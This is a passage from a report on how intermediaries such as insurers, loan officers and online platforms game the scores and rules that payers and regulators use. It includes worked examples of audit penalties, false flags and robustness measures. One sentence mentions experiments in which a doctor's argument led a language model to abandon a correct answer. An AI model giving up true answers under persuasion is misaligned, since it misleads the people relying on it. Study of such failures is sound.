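Every audit requires even honest intermediaries to prove that what they reported was true. Sampling 35 to 200 members from each of 550 contracts means collecting the records of between 19,250 and 110,000 people for each payment year, many of them from doctors who gain nothing from the work. According to RISE's *CMS update*, CMS restored a five-month period for sending records and agreed to space new audits about three months apart after insurers and others complained. Shi found that most compliance costs come at the start, so the burden may ease, though that is less likely if the rules keep changing.

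Honest intermediaries may also leave out true facts that they fear they can't prove. For example, a true diagnosis may be worth $3,000 to an insurer but rest on notes so thin that an auditor would reject it 20 per cent of the time. With a 2 per cent chance of audit and a penalty of $150,000, the average loss from reporting it is $600, so the insurer still reports it. If the payer raises the penalty to $1.5 million to be safe, the average loss is $6,000 and the insurer does better to leave the diagnosis out. A penalty ten times higher than deterrence requires will suppress any true entry that auditors would wrongly reject more than one time in ten, and cautious intermediaries will leave out entries at lower rejection rates than that.

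Under-reporting makes sick patients look healthy, which lowers the payment for their care and may mislead the next doctor who reads the record. A payer can limit it by raising the chance of detection instead of the penalty, by stating in advance what evidence it will accept, and by asking for repayment without a penalty when an error looks honest.

Close supervision could also make people work less carefully, because they resent it or expect the reviewer to catch their mistakes. Berg mentions experiments by Falk and Kosfeld in which people performed worse when they saw monitoring as a form of control. At the mortgage bank, any such effect was too small to cancel the benefit of review.

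A mistaken accusation threatens small organisations most. Humana could afford to challenge the audit rule in court, and had as much as $900 million at stake. A clinic that would have to spend $400,000 on its defence has good reason to accept a $300,000 settlement even if it did nothing wrong, so a settlement is weak evidence of guilt. Vaidya (2026) reports in *CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud* that the wider proposal CMS issued in November 2026 would make it easier to deny or revoke the Medicare enrolment of providers suspected of fraud. Acting on suspicion can stop losses early, but a practice that depends on Medicare patients may close before it can clear its name.

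A payer can reduce these risks by showing the accused the evidence, letting them correct the record, and having someone other than the original investigator hear any appeal.

Automated flags need care because most entries are honest. Suppose 200 of 10,000 entries are false, and a detector flags 80 per cent of the false ones and 5 per cent of the honest ones. It flags 160 false entries and 490 honest ones, so about three quarters of the flags are wrong. A payer that treated each flag as proof would mostly punish honest intermediaries.

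A payer can measure the software's errors in a trial before its flags affect anyone. For several months the software records its flags, but the payer doesn't act on them or show them to the staff who handle claims. Reviewers who don't know which entries the software flagged then check a random sample of flagged and unflagged ones. The payer learns how many flags are wrong, how many false entries the software misses, and whether small clinics or those with unusually sick patients get more than their share of false alarms. The payer can't learn from the trial how intermediaries will behave once the flags have consequences, so it has to keep checking unflagged entries afterward.

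## Measuring how robust a system is

A payer that has changed its formula or increased its audits needs to know whether its decisions have improved. Counting false entries doesn't show this, because decisions can get worse even when manipulation falls. If ten insurers of equal size each inflate their payments by $1,000 per patient and the payer deducts $1,000, every payment is correct even though every report is false. If only one of the ten inflates its payments by $1,000 and the payer deducts the average of $100 from all of them, there is a tenth as much manipulation but every payment is wrong, with nine insurers underpaid by $100 per patient and the tenth overpaid by $900.

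A misreporting rate therefore cannot show how robust a system is, meaning how accurate its decisions remain once intermediaries respond to it. Researchers measure robustness in four main ways. They calculate the error after manipulation of a stated strength, find the largest error possible under any plausible manipulation cost, count the decisions that change while the facts stay the same, or pay people to game the rule.

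### Error at a stated intensity

In their simulated Medicare test, Kaur and colleagues multiplied the predicted change in each input by a number they call the manipulation intensity. At 0 nobody manipulates, at 1 insurers respond as the model predicts, and at 2 insurers change inputs twice as much. The reported 40 per cent reduction in error is for an intensity of 1.

Which rule looks better can depend on the intensity chosen. In the earlier example with one severity score, the true weight was 2, H was 4, and ridge regression lowered the weight to about 1.54. Without any deduction, the two weights compare as follows.

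| Intensity | Added squared error, weight 2 | Added squared error, weight 1.54 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 1.62 |

The lower weight does worse until the intensity reaches about 0.57. A designer who wanted to promote it could publish only the last row. The first row is just as important, because it shows how much worse the system does with this protection when nobody cheats.

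Lv and colleagues measure the strength of manipulation differently, by the share of records that people have manipulated. They studied models already trained on many tables. When 80 per cent of records were manipulated, the accuracy of one such model, TabPFN, fell from 80.5 to 74.8 per cent on credit card data. Their own version, which sees simulated manipulated cases among its examples, stayed at about 80 per cent. These scores are not comparable with scores at an intensity of 0.8, because intensity is how far records move rather than the share that change.

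### Testing several kinds of manipulation

Lv and colleagues also simulated four kinds of behaviour and a mixture of them. In the first two, people weigh a better score against the cost of changing their data. In one, the cost depends on the plain distance between the old and new values, and in the other, it is higher for unusual combinations, such as a high income with a low tax bill. In the third, people see the score with some random error, and in the fourth, manipulation costs some people up to four times as much as others. The adapted model beat ordinary TabPFN in all of these tests, even when its examples came from a different kind of manipulation.

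The researchers then gave their method wrong information on purpose. They added noise to the predicted manipulation, left out some of the inputs that people could change, or used the wrong cost formula. Accuracy fell by no more than 1.2 percentage points on any of seven data sets.

That is encouraging, but the four kinds of behaviour are similar. The third may not be a separate kind, because the published formula averages over the random error, which then cancels out, though the simulation may have worked differently. In all four, people raise their own scores by changing numbers, at some expense or effort. Nobody withholds a bad test result, searches charts only for diagnoses that pay, or re-enters a debt figure until the system approves the loan. A model could therefore do well in all four tests and still fail when an ordinary loan officer manipulates its inputs.

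### The worst case over a range of costs

A payer that doesn't know the manipulation cost can calculate the largest possible error. In the earlier example from Kaur and colleagues, the input's true weight and variance are both 1, and inflation at full weight is 1/H, which is between 0.5 and 2.5. If the payer deducts the midpoint, 1.5, the squared error is at most 1.

Suppose the payer instead halves the weight and deducts nothing. As before, halving the weight cuts inflation to a quarter, so inflation is at most 0.625 and adds at most about 0.39 to the squared error. Underweighting real differences between patients adds another 0.25, for a worst-case total of 41/64, or about 0.64.

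The last column of this table adds a third option, halving the weight and also deducting the midpoint of the remaining inflation, 0.375.

| True value of 1/H | Full weight, deduct 1.5 | Half weight, no deduction | Half weight, deduct 0.375 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 1.5 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 2.5 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.31 |

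When the payer knows the cost, no rule beats the full weight with the right deduction. That rule is fragile because the deduction only cancels the manipulation the payer expected and doesn't reduce the actual amount, which at full weight could be anything from 0.5 to 2.5. At half weight it can only be between 0.125 and 0.625, so a wrong guess matters much less.

Choosing the rule with the smaller worst-case error can also give a larger average error. The full weight with its deduction has the larger worst-case error, but it beats the half weight without a deduction whenever 1/H is between about 0.95 and 2.25, which is most of the range. If every value in the range is equally likely, its average error is 0.33, compared with 0.41 for the half weight. Combining a reduced weight with a deduction makes the worst-case error smaller than under either rule. With the best deduction for each weight,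 the lowest possible worst-case error is about 0.29, at a weight of about 0.59. Frankel and Kartik's example gave the same best weight because the arithmetic is the same whether the payer is unsure of one insurer's cost or costs differ between insurers.

Dropping an input can also reduce the worst-case error. Kaur and colleagues add a second score that has a known cost and a correlation of 0.98 with the first. Shrinking the weights on both scores gives a worst-case error of about 0.24. Dropping the first score, whose cost is uncertain, and shrinking the weight on the second gives about 0.17.

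All these figures depend on the range being right. If 1/H were really 4, the squared error would be 6.25 for the full weight with its deduction and 1.25 for the half weight without one. A range that was right at first can also go out of date, because a rule can change later manipulation costs, as Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026) point out in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*. When colleges made admission tests optional during the pandemic, demand and prices for test preparation fell, and applicants spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. A high payment for one diagnosis could similarly attract firms that sell software for finding it, which would make it cheaper to report. In simulations based partly on admissions data, a rule that allowed for such changes did worse in the first stage but better over the two stages combined.

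### Decisions that change while the facts stay the same

For yes-or-no decisions, a tester can change the reported data, hold everything else fixed, and count how many decisions change. The persuasion experiments similarly counted how often a doctor's argument made a language model abandon a correct answer. With other systems, the tester usually has to simulate the manipulation, and a poor simulation can make a weak system look robust.

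Geary, Gao and Gouk (2026), in *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical*, trained a simple linear model on public credit data and looked for ways an applicant could change the decision at an acceptable cost. With the same model, data and applicants' costs, an older search method found one in 3.8 per cent of cases and a new method found one in 24.9 per cent. A bank that used only the older method would have found less than a sixth as many weak points.

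Geary and colleagues propose a measure called Agreement for judging a simulation. It is the number of decisions changed by both the simulated response and the true best response, divided by the number changed by at least one of them. It equals 1 when both change exactly the same decisions. If the best response changes 100 decisions, the simulated response changes 60, and 50 of these are the same, then 110 decisions are changed by at least one of them, and Agreement is 50/110, or about 0.45.

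The true best response to a complex model is usually impossible to compute, so Agreement can't be calculated directly. Geary and colleagues get around this by discarding every simulated change that fails to win acceptance or costs more than acceptance is worth. A perfectly calculating applicant would also change the decision in every remaining case, so of two simulations that pass this check, the one that changes more decisions must be closer to the best response.

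The 24.9 per cent figure is therefore a minimum, since a better search might find more cases. On its own, a low figure could mean either that the system is robust or that the search was weak.

Weak simulations can also lead to bad defences. Geary and colleagues trained neural networks on the same credit data and tested them against both search methods combined. A network trained to resist the older simulation was right in 56.4 per cent of cases, while one with no protection was right in 61.2 per cent. Training with the new simulation and a better method of adjusting the network raised accuracy to 64.2 per cent.

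Agreement measures how closely a simulation matches perfect calculation, not how closely it matches what people do. The European bank's loan officers ran extra trials even for applicants who had no real chance, which a perfectly calculating officer wouldn't do. A changed decision can also be the right one, since a raised cut-off can shut out deserving applicants unless someone inflates their figures. A tester should therefore count corrected decisions separately from newly wrong ones.

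### Tests with real people

The Kenyan experiment paid people to game its rules, so it did not need to simulate their behaviour. This is the most direct of the four measures, but it is expensive, and the result applies only to similar people given similar rewards and time.

Testing a system on simulated people can give opposite results depending on how the researcher assumes people behave. In *Beyond Rational Illusion*, Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) designed one classifier for people who calculate their best response perfectly and another for people who dread losses, misjudge probabilities and know only roughly how close they are to passing. The table gives each classifier's accuracy at predicting from census data whether someone has a high income.

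| How the simulated people behave | Classifier for perfect calculators | Classifier for biased people |
|---|---|---|
| All calculate perfectly | 78.5% | 75.3% |
| All are biased | 72.4% | 81.5% |
| 20% calculate perfectly, 80% are biased | 74.3% | 78.7% |

Each classifier performs best when people behave as its designers assumed. One designed for people who calculate perfectly may set its cut-off too high and reject honest people who qualify, because many of the expected manipulators never try.

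Lv and colleagues also used records of how real people had changed their data in two experiments that Ebrahimi and others published in 2025. In a hiring task, the classifier for biased people was right in 79.8 per cent of cases, compared with 68.4 per cent for the other classifier. In a medical task, the figures were 78.3 and 71.9 per cent. Lv and colleagues do not report whether the participants had money at stake. The results may also apply poorly to insurers, whose analysts and software probably calculate more carefully than a person filling in a form.

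### When the audited party can game the score

A regulator may judge an organisation by a score that the organisation can influence. Suppose an insurer has submitted 1,000 diagnosis codes, 100 of them false, and the regulator judges it by the share that medical records support. The insurer can raise that share from 90 to 95 per cent by adding 1,000 minor but well-documented codes, without removing any of the false ones.

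Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, study a similar problem on online platforms. A detector scores each post for harmfulness, and the regulator averages the scores of the posts that the platform recommends. In their main example, three harmful posts originally score 0.85 to 0.95, but 0.10 to 0.15 after rewording. If the regulator allows an average of up to 0.20, the platform can recommend only reworded harmful posts and still pass.

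The proposed remedy is to group versions that mean the same thing and give each the highest score in its group. The platform then gains nothing by rewording, much as Medicare's equal weights for diabetes remove the gain from moving a patient between categories. When a simulated platform chose the most profitable mix that would pass, the share of harmful posts fell from 100 to 7.4 per cent.

This method also gives a guarantee. The share of harmful posts cannot exceed

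M/α + η

- M is the platform's average score under the new method.
- α is the lowest group score among the harmful groups.
- η is an allowance for wrong labels.

If M is 0.20, α is 0.85 and no labels are wrong, at most 23.5 per cent of the recommended posts can be harmful. This holds for every mix of the listed versions, so the regulator can publish the test without weakening it.

The guarantee can become worthless if the detector misses one kind of harm. If the highest score in some harmful group is only 0.05, the limit is 0.20/0.05, or 400 per cent. The regulator also cannot use an average error rate for η, because the platform could show only the versions with wrong labels. The guarantee does not cover versions that nobody has listed. Burnat and Davidson tested the method only with invented scores, so it is unclear how often a real detector would be good enough.

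### Can a single score be trusted?

A score depends on the data behind it, even if nobody has gamed the score. Kaur and colleagues assume that the payer has unmanipulated data, perhaps from before it introduced the rule or from a programme that gives no reason to manipulate. If the supposedly unmanipulated data already contain inflation of 1, and a new rule raises it to 1.2, a test against those data will detect only the extra 0.2. Medicare has this problem to some extent, since coding has also become more intense in traditional Medicare.

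A score also covers only the manipulations the tester thought of. A test that inserted false entries into credit reports would have missed the sale of authorised-user accounts, in which every entry can be true.

Once a test is public, designers can tune their systems to pass it. If a bank knows that the test raises every applicant's income by 10 per cent, it can choose a lending rule that withstands that change but still fails when loan officers leave out debts. A tester could keep some manipulations secret and change them each year. Secrecy matters less when a system is guaranteed to withstand every manipulation in a stated range, but people may still find one outside it.

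A useful report on robustness would therefore contain several results and enough detail for others to question them:

- who supplies each input, what they could gain by changing it, and which manipulations the tester tried and left out
- where the baseline data came from, and why the tester believes they are honest
- the error at several intensities, including zero, in dollars or wrong decisions
- the worst-case error, with the evidence for the range of costs
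- how many decisions changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right, and which search method found them
- who bears the errors, for instance small clinics or patients whose doctors refuse to exaggerate
- the date of the test, since costs and behaviour change

A robustness measurement should also include margins of error, which can be harder to establish when people manipulate their data. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) examines a method that gives a set of possible answers and controls how often the set includes the true one. In one setting where the data change a lot in response to the rule, the method needs about 11 times as much data as it would without manipulation to be equally reliable. The data change more when manipulation is easier.

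Of these studies, only Burnat and Davidson's links its measure to official reporting rules, and those rules concern online platforms. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has proposed that platforms collect safety metrics when they test recommender systems. It names gaming as a major risk, but it means users manipulating rankings, not platforms manipulating their own scores. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors also make safety evaluation a practical part of compliance for platforms. Both concern what platforms show people, not the data that insurers, clinicians or loan officers enter about those people.
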